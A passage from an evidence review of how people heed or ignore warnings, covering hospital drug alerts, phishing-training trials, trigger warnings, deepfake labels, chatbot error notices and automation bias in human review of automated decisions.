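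Some clinicians do seem to distinguish between alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* follows one alert, used from 2020 to 2024, for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted 63% of 2,361 alerts, with a rate of 70% for patients with the slowest breakdown and 61% for the intermediate group. They accepted only 40% when the record showed that the patient had already had a drug of this kind, and the paper's counts imply that they accepted about 96% of the rest. A patient's history with a drug can be a good reason to override the alert, so this pattern looks more like judgement than habit.

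There is also some evidence of fatigue. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a survey of nurses in British hospitals. Those who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who received fewer than ten. But the nurses judged their own vigilance, and the busiest wards may differ in other ways.

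Hospitals can also sort alerts by importance. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* examines a hospital where mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54.2%, and reminders 1.0%. These groups contained different kinds of problem, so the level of the alert may not explain the whole difference. Still, more than 52,000 reminders stopped only 517 prescriptions and added to the messages that staff had to dismiss.

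### When ignoring a warning is rational

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in 2009 that people who reject security advice are often right to do so. His paper, *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities*, compares the harm that advice could prevent with the time everyone spends following it. In one example, an attack hits 1% of users a year, and each victim loses ten hours. That averages six minutes per user per year, or about one second a day. If the advice takes longer than that to follow each day, users lose more time to it than to the attack, even if it prevents every case.

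Whether a warning is worth heeding depends on how often it is true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that heeding a false warning wastes five minutes and ignoring a true one loses ten hours. Heeding the warning then saves time on average only if more than one in 121 is true. The same trade-off sets the best criterion for rare dangers. It makes sense to heed malware warnings, which are almost always true, and it can make sense to ignore a certificate warning on a familiar site that has shown the same error for years.

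Akhawe and Felt quote Herley's remark that users "appear to neglect even basic" precautions, but their data show that this is not generally true. The data do not refute his calculation, however, because users were most likely to heed the most accurate warnings, as the calculation implies they should.

Some people have much more to lose than the average user when they ignore a connection warning. Felt and colleagues mention dissidents, who can end up in prison for continuing past one. In 2011, Syrian internet users saw such warnings when the country's telecoms ministry allegedly attacked their connections to Facebook. Someone who has learned to dismiss these warnings may do so again on the one occasion when the stakes are high.

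The experiments also suggest that many people who dismiss warnings are not weighing the danger against what they would lose by heeding them. After three weeks, Vance's students still rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6 out of 7, yet those who saw the fixed design were installing almost half of the apps that asked for those permissions. More students kept refusing when the warning's look changed, although the danger and what they would lose by refusing stayed the same. Chrome's redesign likewise nearly doubled adherence without making the warnings more accurate. Some users may have reasonably taken the blue button as advice from the browser, but then they were relying on its judgement instead of their own.

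### Which warnings people heed

The best evidence is for a layout that interrupts the user and makes the safe choice the easy one. Google tested this in a controlled experiment, and the gain lasted for months. The evidence for changing a warning's appearance comes from a much smaller controlled experiment. Accuracy seems to matter a great deal, since people heeded reliable malware warnings far more often than unreliable certificate warnings and dismissed most of the hospital alerts. But those warnings also differed in design, frequency and the harm they described, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of accuracy.

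Better explanations have had less effect. Chrome's simpler wording barely affected behaviour, and users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of the older connection warnings. The evidence on extra clicks is mixed. In 2013, users continued past Chrome's malware warning more often than Firefox's, although Chrome's took two clicks and Firefox's took one. Felt and colleagues cite later work in which extra clicks raised adherence to warnings by 2% to 15%.

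A designer who can make only one improvement should usually remove false alarms. People then see fewer warnings and have better reason to heed those that remain. Removing false alarms also makes it safer to use a layout that steers people towards refusing to proceed. If most warnings are false, such a layout will mostly stop people from doing harmless things, and they may look for a way to turn the warnings off.

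## Training employees to recognise phishing

Phishing emails that get past an employer's filters usually carry no warning, so employers try to teach staff to recognise them. Most run an annual awareness course, typically online videos with a quiz. Many also use embedded training, which sends staff simulated phishing emails and immediately gives a lesson to anyone who clicks on one.

The theory behind this training is that people learn best right after a mistake. According to *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025), a team including Lorrie Cranor proposed in 2007 that phishing lessons should follow a real decision about a realistic email. Laboratory studies supported the idea, as volunteers became better at spotting phishing and remembered what they had learned for at least several days. But volunteers have set aside time to learn, and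 in one of these studies they spent 15 minutes on the training.

### A trial with 19,500 hospital employees

Ho and colleagues studied how people respond to phishing emails while busy with other work, using data from UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre whose slogan for staff is "Be a Human Firewall". In 2023 the centre randomly assigned more than 19,500 employees to five groups and sent everyone one simulated phishing email a month for eight months, using ten different emails. Employees in the control group who clicked saw an ordinary error page. Those in the other four groups saw a lesson, which was either a static page or an interactive exercise. The lesson covered either phishing in general or the particular email that had fooled them.

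The table shows the share of recipients who clicked on six of the ten emails.

| Subject of the email | No training | Average of the four training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Enrolment in benefits | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Document to sign | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

Across all ten emails, the trained groups clicked about 12% of the time and the control group about 14%, a statistically significant difference of 1.7 percentage points. The choice of email affected click rates far more than training did. Training worked best against the login email, which fooled few people anyway, and hardly changed the response to the vacation email, which fooled almost a third.

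An employer without a control group could easily mistake a fall in clicks for evidence that training worked. If it sent the vacation email in January and the password email in December, clicks would fall by more than 90% even if nobody had learned anything.

The benefit was small partly because few people received much training. Only employees who clicked saw a lesson, so a typical campaign taught about one in ten, and the averages for the trained groups include people who never saw one. Employees who avoided one phishing email could still click on a later one, and 56% of all employees clicked at least once during the eight months. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Completion was about as low for first lessons (23%) as for later ones (24%), so boredom with repetition does not explain it. The 1.7-point benefit therefore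 reflects embedded training as employers run it, and a lesson that people studied might do more.

Ho and colleagues found no significant difference in how often employees clicked on phishing links between those who had just finished the annual course and those who had taken it long before. Earlier studies had found that gains on security quizzes disappear within months, so the recent group should have clicked less if the course was useful. However, every employee had to take the course, so this comparison would miss any benefit that did not fade.

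### The employees who finished their lessons

Ho and colleagues found a larger improvement among people who finished an interactive lesson. Their odds of clicking on a later email were 19% lower than those of people in the same groups who had not finished one. But employees chose whether to finish, so the difference may be a selection effect. People who answer every question in a security exercise may already be more careful with email, and they would then click less whatever the lesson contained.

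The researchers argue against that explanation. If careful people are the ones who finish lessons, those who finished a static page should also have clicked less afterwards, and they did not. But finishing a static page only required pressing a button at the bottom, whereas finishing an interactive lesson required answering all its questions, so the people who did so may have been unusually careful. In the randomised comparison, employees assigned to interactive lessons clicked about as often as those assigned to static pages, though so few people finished that this comparison could easily miss a real benefit.

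Even if the lesson caused the whole 19% reduction and every employee finished one, an email that fools 31% of staff would still fool about 27%.

### False reassurance and useful reminders

In an earlier trial, embedded training seemed to do harm. Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun (2022), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months and sent each eight simulated phishing emails. Half saw a lesson if they fell for one, for example by entering a password. That half clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 times for the other half.

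A questionnaire suggested that some employees may have clicked again because the lesson page had made them feel safe. Among respondents who remembered the page, 43% said it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that "the company is protecting me from bad emails". Some may have thought that the company had just stopped a real attack. But only 151 people completed the questionnaire, and their answers cannot show that feeling safe led anyone to click again.

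The company also tested warnings above the simulated emails, and these cut clicks by about two thirds. The effect may be smaller in everyday use, because the company added the warnings only to its own simulations. Staff could learn that these warnings were always right, whereas a filter that flagged every suspicious email would sometimes be wrong.

A trained group might improve even if the lesson teaches little, because the test reminds people that phishing exists. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effect of the lesson from that of the reminder. They sent three simulated phishing emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees of a Swiss company. Some of those who entered their details on the fake website saw a lesson immediately. Others saw no lesson, but the next morning they got an email, copied to their manager, warning that another failure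 would mean compulsory training. The control group received no feedback.

Among employees who fell for at least one email and got no response (the control group), 24% fell for two and 8% for all three. With the lesson, the figures were 21% and less than 1%, and with the warning email they were 14% and 1.5%. The lesson did better than no response mostly because fewer people fell for all three emails, about ten in the control group and one in the lesson group. The lesson was no better than the warning email, which contained no advice on spotting phishing. In interviews, even employees who had failed at least two tests did not find the lessons new or useful.

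The researchers conclude that embedded training works as a reminder. A recent reminder may make phishing seem less rare, which would counter the prevalence effect. But the email also carried a mild threat and involved the manager, so the trial cannot show that the reminder alone would have been enough. A lesson the next day worked about as well as the usual immediate one, and offering a box of chocolates for reporting phishing did not make people safer. The interviews found that some employees had taken the lesson page as a sign that the company had blocked a real attack, which supports the earlier suspicion about false reassurance.

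### Training everyone in advance

An employer can avoid the problem of unread lessons by training people before it tests them. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, studied 12,511 employees of a US financial technology firm. One group watched lectures and took a quiz, another also practised on example emails, and a control group had no training until the study was over. Each employee then received one simulated phishing email. The click rate was 10.5% among trained employees and 9.8% in the control group, a difference that could easily be chance.

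The control group had only 462 people, because the firm needed most employees to complete their annual training to meet its legal obligations. A group that small gives a margin of error of nearly three percentage points in either direction. The trial therefore makes a large overall benefit unlikely but does not rule out one as small as the 1.7 points at UC San Diego Health.

A Purdue University poster, *Does Phishing Training Work?*, apparently describes an earlier stage of the same trial, with about 4,000 employees. It states that training had an impact and that interactive training raised reporting of suspicious emails by 37%. In the full sample, the reporting rate was 9.9% with interactive training and 8.9% without any, a relative increase of about 11% that was not statistically significant.

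The one sign that training helped was that its effect was about nine points more favourable on hard emails than on easy ones. Rozema and Davis treat this result with caution, partly because the same vendor wrote both the emails and the training, and may have taught employees to spot its own style. Email difficulty had a clearer effect, with 7% of people clicking on easy emails and 15% on hard ones. Attackers can also produce convincing emails more cheaply now. Rozema and Davis cite evidence that phishing messages written by language models are as effective as those written by human experts.

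Proofpoint, the training vendor whose platform UC San Diego Health used, acknowledges that large controlled evaluations "found almost zero efficacy" for annual training and phishing programmes.

### Why some people keep clicking

Some employees click on phishing emails repeatedly, and their employers may conclude that each click strengthens a bad habit. *Research Note—Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined this idea using records of 19,341 university employees and 17 simulated campaigns. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not.

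That gap could appear even if clicking on one email had no effect on whether someone clicked on the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one employee in ten always has a 50% chance of clicking and everyone else always has a 5% chance. Most people who click on the first email then come from the high-risk group, so about 29% of those who click on the first also click on the second. About 7% of those who did not click on the first email click on the second.

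To separate habits from such stable differences, Hydari and colleagues used statistical models that adjust for employees' earlier behaviour and characteristics. They estimate that clicking on one email and seeing the lesson that followed raised the chance of clicking on the next by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. They conclude that stable differences may account for about 85–90% of the apparent habit, but this figure depends on the lower estimate. With the higher one, the share is about 40%. Every employee who clicked also reached a lesson, so the effect of a click without a lesson cannot be estimated from the records.

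If stable differences between employees are the main cause, a list of repeat clickers mostly identifies people who need better technical protection or a different way of working. More of the same lessons will do little for them, though better lessons might help. When a click led to a plain lesson page, it raised the chance of clicking on the next email by about six percentage points. The increase almost disappeared when the page addressed the emotions or mental shortcuts the email had exploited and also asked people to report phishing. But the university did not assign these designs at random, and each one accompanied a particular email, so differences between the emails may explain some of the result.

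### The case for training

The most encouraging recent figures come from *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025), which followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 companies in one European group for a year. Anyone who fell for a simulated phishing email had to complete a short course before going back to work. The share of these emails that succeeded fell from 8.5% in January to about 4.2% in the last quarter.

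The study had no untrained control group, so other causes could explain the fall. The researchers compared later months with January and with an industry benchmark from KnowBe4, a company that sells phishing training. January is a single month, and the success rates of individual emails ranged from zero to 36%, so a different mix of emails could have produced much of the decline. Also, the August low of 2.8% came when many staff were on holiday.

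Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of employees who fell for one email never fell for another. This is weak evidence that the lessons worked, because in the 2022 trial by Lain and colleagues, 69% of those who clicked once never clicked again, and half the employees in that trial received no lessons. The new recruits provide better evidence for training. During hiring periods they made up less than 10% of the workforce but accounted for about a quarter of successful attacks. Training may have made the other employees safer, though newcomers also know less about what the company's ordinary emails look like.

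Three experiments published in *MIS Quarterly* in 2025 support sending feedback to everyone after a phishing simulation ends. Thousands of students received simulated phishing emails. Some got a lesson as soon as they clicked, while others got a message days later whether or not they had clicked. According to the University of South Florida, the message sent to everyone helped people recognise scams and stay alert for months. One of the researchers, Gert-Jan de Vreede, suggests in Stevens Institute of Technology's *Casting a Wider Net to Detect Phishing Scams* that people who learn of their mistake immediately may feel embarrassed and become defensive.

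These results fit the other evidence. A typical campaign at UC San Diego Health taught 90% of employees nothing. A message to everyone reaches those employees too, and it works as a reminder even for people who learn nothing new. But the participants were students, and the two universities did not report the size of the benefit in their accounts. KnowBe4 also supported the project with research funding, technical expertise and software licences for more than 12,000 users. An independent trial with employees would be more convincing.

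### One click among 1,000 employees

The "human firewall" slogan treats a workforce as a barrier, but a barrier made of many people has many places to fail. Suppose an attacker emails 1,000 employees, each of whom has an independent 2% chance of clicking. The chance that nobody clicks is

0.98¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0000000017

or about one in 600 million. If training halved each person's risk to 1%, the chance that nobody clicks would still be only about one in 23,000. For an even chance of no clicks, each employee's risk would have to be about one in 1,400. In the San Diego trial, even the least successful emails fooled almost 2% of recipients.

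Employees' clicks are not fully independent, because colleagues may warn each other or share the same misunderstanding, but zero clicks is still an unrealistic goal for a large workforce. The value of halving the risk depends on how much harm each click does. If each click infects one computer, reducing the expected number from 20 to 10 halves the damage. But if one stolen password is enough to bring down the organisation, the reduction is almost worthless, and money would be better spent on phishing-resistant sign-in methods.

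### Reporting as collective detection

A large workforce helps the defenders because more people can report a suspicious email. If each of the 1,000 employees has a 2% chance of reporting the email, at least one report is as certain as at least one click. A single report can protect everyone who has not yet opened the email, if someone checks the report and removes the other copies.

In their 2022 trial, Lain and colleagues added a report button to the company's email program. Employees reported about 9% of the simulated phishing emails and kept reporting throughout the 15 months. About 10% of the reports came within five minutes of the email's arrival, and 30–40% within half an hour. The researchers estimate that if an attacker targeted 100 employees at a company of 1,000, those employees would send between eight and 25 reports, with a high probability of at least one in the first five minutes.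 If reports arrive independently, that probability is between 57% and 93%.

The button also helped against real attacks. In five months, employees' reports led the researchers to 252 large phishing campaigns totalling 28,830 emails. Over the whole trial, employees reported real emails 7,191 times, but most of these reports were false alarms. About half concerned harmless emails, and another third concerned spam or unwanted newsletters. An automatic filter sorted nearly all the reports, leaving the security staff about 1.5 decisions a day. False alarms therefore took staff little time, so employees could report an email without being sure about it.

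Reports do not always come in time to prevent the first click. In the trial by Rozema and Davis, someone reported the email before anyone clicked in 36–55% of campaigns, depending on the group, and training made no significant difference. Employees clicked on 10.4% of the emails and reported 9.6%, so this is roughly what one would expect if people click and report equally fast. A later report can still limit the number of victims. But when an attacker writes to only one employee, no colleague can report the email first.

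## Content warnings and labels

Content warnings and labels give users a sign of danger that phishing emails lack, but they don't block the content. Even when a platform covers a disturbing image with a warning screen, users can uncover it with one tap.

Labels can serve three aims, and each needs its own measure of success. A warning about distressing material works if people avoid the material or feel less distress when they see it. A label on a fake video works if viewers disbelieve the content. A notice that a chatbot makes mistakes works if users reject its wrong answers and still benefit from its right ones.

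### Warnings about distressing material

Many researchers use "trigger warning" and "content warning" to mean the same thing, while others reserve "trigger warning" for warnings aimed at people who have experienced trauma, as *Typology of content warnings and trigger warnings* explains. Advocates expect warnings to help people avoid distressing material or prepare for it emotionally.

Experiments have not found clear evidence that warnings reduce distress or help people avoid the material. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2024) combined the results of 12 studies. Nine of these measured how people felt after seeing the material, and warnings made no difference to their distress, fear or anxiety. In five studies, people who had read a warning were more anxious before seeing the material. People generally viewed the material at about the same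 rate with or without a warning, but in some circumstances a warning made them more likely to view it.

Most of the studies included trauma survivors as well as other people, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Caution*, so the result does not come only from people without trauma. The average could still hide a benefit to a few people. The researchers note that warnings typically describe possible reactions without explaining how to reduce them, which may be why warnings don't prepare people.

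Laboratory studies may not show how often people avoid content that carries a warning, because volunteers may feel obliged to look. One of the researchers told PsyPost that taking part in one is "inherently coercive". Bridgland and two colleagues therefore asked 261 people aged 17 to 25 to keep a diary of the warnings they saw on social media over seven days. According to Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025), nearly 90% of those who saw a warning chose to view the content, usually out of curiosity. People with more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, anxiety or depression were no more likely to avoid it than anyone else.

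Bridgland describes a "forbidden fruit" effect, in which a warning as short as "TW" makes people wonder what they are missing. But the diary study cannot show that warnings attract people, because it had no comparison without warnings. On a social media feed, people see unmarked content without choosing to, so a warning may reduce exposure even if only one person in ten heeds it.

People may also overestimate how cautious a warning will make them. In *Students' Beliefs About Trigger Warnings*, 48% of students expected a warning to make them avoid the material, and 71% expected it to make others do so.

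The British Psychological Society's *Do trigger warnings work as intended?* reports proponents' argument that warnings help people choose whether to engage with upsetting material. This is the best defence of content warnings, and it doesn't depend on their reducing distress. Someone who reads a warning and watches the video anyway has made a choice they wouldn't have had without the warning. Bridgland still uses warnings in her own classes, but she tells students that the warnings won't change how they feel and encourages them to take steps to manage their reactions.

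If a warning is meant to let viewers choose whether to look, it should give them enough information to decide, and "sensitive content" does not. *Adding brief content-related information to sensitive-content screens* (2025) tested short descriptions on the screens that cover such images. Most participants uncovered the image anyway, and the descriptions made neither the screen nor the image more upsetting. Platforms could therefore describe what an image shows without adding to viewers' distress.

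### Deepfakes that viewers know are fake

A deepfake is a video made with AI in which someone appears to say or do something they never did. Viewers who learn that a confession is a deepfake should give it no weight, because it is not evidence. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested whether people do this. They ran three experiments with 673 participants in total and registered their hypotheses and methods in advance.

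In the first two experiments, participants watched a video in which a fictional local official appeared to admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer appeared to confess to eating meat. Some participants first read a specific warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake". In the second experiment, others read only a general reminder that deepfakes exist. The bribery experiments also had a control group, which watched a version where slot machine noise drowned out the incriminating words. Participants rated guilt on a scale from −3 (definitely not) through 0 ("impossible to say") to +3 (definitely yes).

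In the second experiment, the average rating was 2.14 after a deepfake with no warning, 0.62 after one with the specific warning, and −0.29 in the control group. The warning therefore removed a little over 60% of the video's influence. The table shows the share of participants in the second and third experiments who judged the person guilty and gave the video's content as a reason.

| Warning before the video | Bribe, deepfake | Bribe, real video | Meat, deepfake | Meat, real video |
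|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 89.7% | 87.5% | 83.3% |
| Deepfakes exist | 62.5% | 82.1% | Not tested | Not tested |
| This video is a deepfake | 47.1% | 65.8% | 56.0% | 78.9% |

Many viewers accepted the warning but relied on the video anyway. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who saw the specific warning agreed that the video was a deepfake, and 28 of those 52 (54%) still cited its content as a reason to think the official guilty. In the other two experiments, the proportions were 45% and 50%.

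These viewers may have been rational. Clark and Lewandowsky seem to have counted anyone who answered at least "maybe yes" as agreeing, and someone who only half believes a warning has reason to give the confession some weight. The researchers also acknowledge that the fictional setting was ambiguous. Participants knew almost nothing about the official beyond what the video showed, and some may have treated it as part of the story they had to judge.

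*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a 2021 study of more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants found manipulated videos of a real politician far less believable than genuine ones, yet the fakes still lowered their opinion of the politician. Fact-checks further reduced belief in the videos but did not repair the politicians' reputations. Most of the damage had faded on its own by the end of the week.

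Giving people reasons to distrust a speaker does not seem to make a deepfake warning more effective. In the two experiments reported in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, a specific warning only partly reduced the effect of a fake accusation, and it worked no better when participants also received reasons to distrust the witness.

The general reminder in the bribery experiment lowered participants' guilt ratings for the deepfake, but also for the real video, from 2.18 to 1.49. It did not make them more likely to think the video was fake. In signal detection terms, participants demanded more evidence before believing any video, without clearly becoming better at telling real from fake. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings for this reason.

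A specific warning can also do harm if it is wrong. When the researchers put one on the real bribery video, viewers became more likely to think the video was fake. The same mistake had no significant effect with the influencer's video. People caught on camera can exploit such doubts by claiming that genuine footage is a deepfake, an advantage known as the "liar's dividend".

### Labels on AI-generated images

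Larger experiments with real misinformation show that labels do some good. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed each of 7,579 Americans one social media post containing an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. Some participants saw the post with a label and others without one.

Labels reduced belief in the post's claims by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. A shift of 0.25 would move a typical viewer from the 50th percentile of belief to about the 40th. Participants also said they were less likely to share labelled posts, by 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations. These effects are small, and people's actual sharing may differ from what they report.

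The label's wording made some difference. A label can describe how content was made, for example "AI-generated", or warn that the content may mislead. In the first experiment, an "AI-generated" label reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.27 for "manipulated" and 0.23 for "false", though the gap between "AI-generated" and "false" could be chance. In the second, a label saying that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people reduced belief the most, by 0.34 standard deviations. Labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people said they would engage with the post.

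How content was made is a poor guide to whether it misleads. A label on everything made with AI would cast doubt on an AI-generated diagram that illustrates a true fact, but leave a genuine photograph with a false caption unmarked. Wittenberg and colleagues cite research in which people judged headlines labelled as AI-generated to be less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false, because they assumed that AI had invented the whole story. The Wittenberg experiments used only misleading images, so they could not measure whether labels also reduce belief in accurate ones.

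Many labelling schemes that companies and lawmakers propose cover all AI-generated media. Labels that warn of misleading content are more useful to the viewer, but someone has to establish that each item is misleading before labelling it, so many misleading items will have no label.

Incomplete labelling may also lead users to assume that the platform has checked everything it did not label, which researchers call the implied truth effect. Some extra trust in unlabelled posts is justified. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 posts are fake and the platform labels ten of the fakes. The chance that an unlabelled post is fake falls from 20% to 10 in 90, or about 11%. But a user who treats a missing label as proof of authenticity will believe the other ten fakes more readily. If the platform labelled only one of the 20 fakes, an unlabelled post would still have a 19% chance of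 being fake, and almost any extra trust would be a mistake. Wittenberg and colleagues showed each participant a single post, so their study did not measure how labels affect belief in unlabelled posts nearby.

### Notices that a chatbot can make mistakes

A standing notice such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" appears with right and wrong answers alike. Unlike a label on a known fake, it doesn't help users tell which answers are wrong. At best, it leads them to check more often.

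*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested such warnings with a simulated medical task. Participants looked at images of fictitious tissue samples and decided whether each had more dark or light cells. For the first 60 samples, an AI system recommended an answer. It was wrong about ten of them, which all had the same mix of colours. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI. The table shows how often they misclassified samples with the mix that the AI got wrong.

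| Participants | Information at the start | AI on | AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 students | None about errors | 29% | 19% |
| | The AI is right 80% of the time | 20% | 13% |
| | The AI is wrong 20% of the time | 13% | 7% |
| 198 people online | None about errors | 30% | 28% |
| | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 14% |
| 243 people online | None about errors | 35% | 24% |
| | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% | 15% |
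| | Same warning, but no AI help at any point | 4% | 6% |

The general warning reduced errors in the second experiment, but in the third, which repeated the test, it made no significant difference while the AI was on. People without AI help misclassified 4% of these samples. Those with both the AI and the warning made about eight times as many errors, which is a clear case of automation bias.

Vicente and Matute argue that the warning still protected people in the third experiment once the AI was off. The unwarned group then made significantly more errors than the group that never had AI help, while the warned group did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly, so the evidence for this protection is weak.

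A second team found a benefit on one task but not on another. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people two logic questions from a law school admission test and asked them to estimate the number of beans in two jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and could then change their answers. The researchers made the advice on the logic questions wrong about half the time. Below every piece of advice, one group saw a reminder to verify the information.

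Bo and colleagues measured the reminder's effect by dividing the rate at which people followed good advice by the rate at which they followed bad advice. The reminder raised this ratio on the logic questions but not on the jars, and it did not significantly improve the accuracy of final answers on either task. The increase on the logic questions could be chance, because Bo and colleagues ran about a dozen tests of the ratio, counting those for two other designs and for several ways of scoring the jar estimates. They suspect that people would learn to ignore a fixed reminder, as people do with other repeated warnings.

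ChatGPT's own notice that it can make mistakes had no detectable effect in a trial with 186 medical students. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, asked the students to choose between two diagnoses in each of three written cases. Each student then read an argument for the other diagnosis, presented as ChatGPT's. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% without it. The odds ratio was 1.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 2.59, so the results are consistent with the notice halving or doubling the odds of a change. The cases were deliberately ambiguous, so the advice was not plainly wrong, and the students followed it so rarely that a warning had little room to reduce their reliance on it.

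This evidence is thin because all three studies used short, artificial tasks, and none followed people who had seen the same notice for months. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews related research and concludes that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures it examined. It also found that few studies measured whether people became sceptical or checked anything, rather than whether they followed the answer.

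Regular users may learn little from a notice that AI makes mistakes. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), most survey respondents already knew this, and they disliked vague warnings about it. The researchers advise companies not to repeat the notice at every prompt, though they think new users may need more reminders. The survey measured what people prefer, which may not be what makes them check the output.

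Checking also takes time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one answer in 20 is wrong and each check takes three minutes. A user who checks everything spends an hour per error found, and may reasonably decide not to bother. If a more specific cue flagged a quarter of the answers, and these contained four fifths of the errors, a user who checked only those would spend about 19 minutes per error.

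Blanchard and colleagues found some evidence that more specific help works. In one study, descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people detect its errors in three kinds of task. In another, citing sources, which makes an answer quicker to check, reduced reliance on wrong answers. Explanations alone made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, including the wrong ones.

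## Human approval of automated decisions

Human-in-the-loop approval requires a person to decide every time, whereas a notice that a chatbot can make mistakes lets users choose whether to check its answers. A person reviewing a decision usually sees the machine's answer along with the case, and so looks for a reason to reject that answer instead of working out their own.

### How the machine's answer shapes the review

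People's judgements tend to stay close to the first answer they see, an effect called anchoring. According to Mitchell and colleagues, people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. A caseworker who would have rated a claimant's risk at 3 out of 10 might settle on 5 after seeing the software's rating of 7.

Reviewers may also look for less evidence once they have an answer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check independently. Reviewers may therefore check least when a mistake is hardest to spot.

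Refusing an automated decision takes more effort than approving it. Approval may need only a click, but a reviewer who refuses usually has to find the error, work out a better answer and justify it to someone. Refusing can also be risky, because a reviewer can blame the software after approving a bad decision but not after refusing a good one.

Employers can add to these pressures. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes the experience of Debby Day, who reviewed cases for the US health insurer Cigna for nearly 15 years. Day said she kept finding errors in files that nurses had prepared, such as the wrong name, body part or disease. In one file, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day corrected the file, which prevented an almost certain denial. She said her managers did not want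 to hear about the mistakes, put her on a performance improvement plan and told her to work faster.

### Automation bias and rubber-stamping

Automation bias is the undue acceptance of a machine's output. Researchers documented it in aviation long before current AI, and it has technical, psychological and social causes (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). Relying on a system that is usually right becomes a bias only when the reviewer has good evidence of a mistake and still accepts the system's output.

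Rubber-stamping means approving without an examination that could have led to refusal. Automation bias can cause it, because a reviewer who trusts a system enough may stop checking its decisions. So can a quota, a lack of time, a missing file or a lack of authority, even if the reviewer distrusts the system. It can also happen without a machine, since a doctor could rubber-stamp the nurses' files that Day checked. A rubber-stamped decision may be correct, whereas automation bias causes harm when the machine is wrong.

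Time pressure and too much trust in software need different remedies. Teaching reviewers to be sceptical won't help if they have two seconds per case, and extra time may not help if they are sure the software is right.

### Teachers reviewing a wrong grade

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether people are less likely to correct a mistake when they think an AI made it. They showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested score of 5 out of 10. They randomly assigned the teachers to be told that the score came from a colleague or from an AI grading system.

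Teachers saw an incorrect score of 5 in both versions. In the harsh version, four of the student's five answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so the fair grade was 2. Teachers had a list showing which answers were correct, and they then entered the grade they thought the work deserved. The table shows how far their grades were from the fair one, on average. A teacher who accepted the 5 would be three points off in either version.

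| Suggested score | Fair grade | Points out, "colleague" label | Points out, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (harsh) | 8 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 5 (lenient) | 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

When the score was too harsh, the AI label made teachers' grades less accurate than the colleague label did. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label increased the average error by 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the average error with the colleague label. Without the adjustment, the increase was about 14%. The label made no significant difference when the score was too lenient.

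The AI label made an already poor check somewhat worse. With either label, teachers in the harsh version closed only about half the gap between the suggested score and the fair grade, although the list of correct answers made the fair grade easy to work out. Anchoring probably explains some of this, but no group graded the exercise without a suggested score, so the experiment can't show how much.

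It is also unclear why the label mattered only for harsh scores. "When it's being strict, people read that as competence," one of the researchers, Rigissa Megalokonomou, says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. In the study's analysis, teachers' views of the grader's ability accounted for about 73% of the effect. However, teachers gave those views after grading the work. On average, they also rated the human grader as more able than the AI in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to the AI because it seemed more competent.

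The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. The differences between these groups and other teachers are uncertain, but the results give no reason to expect people who are confident with technology to be better at catching its mistakes.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

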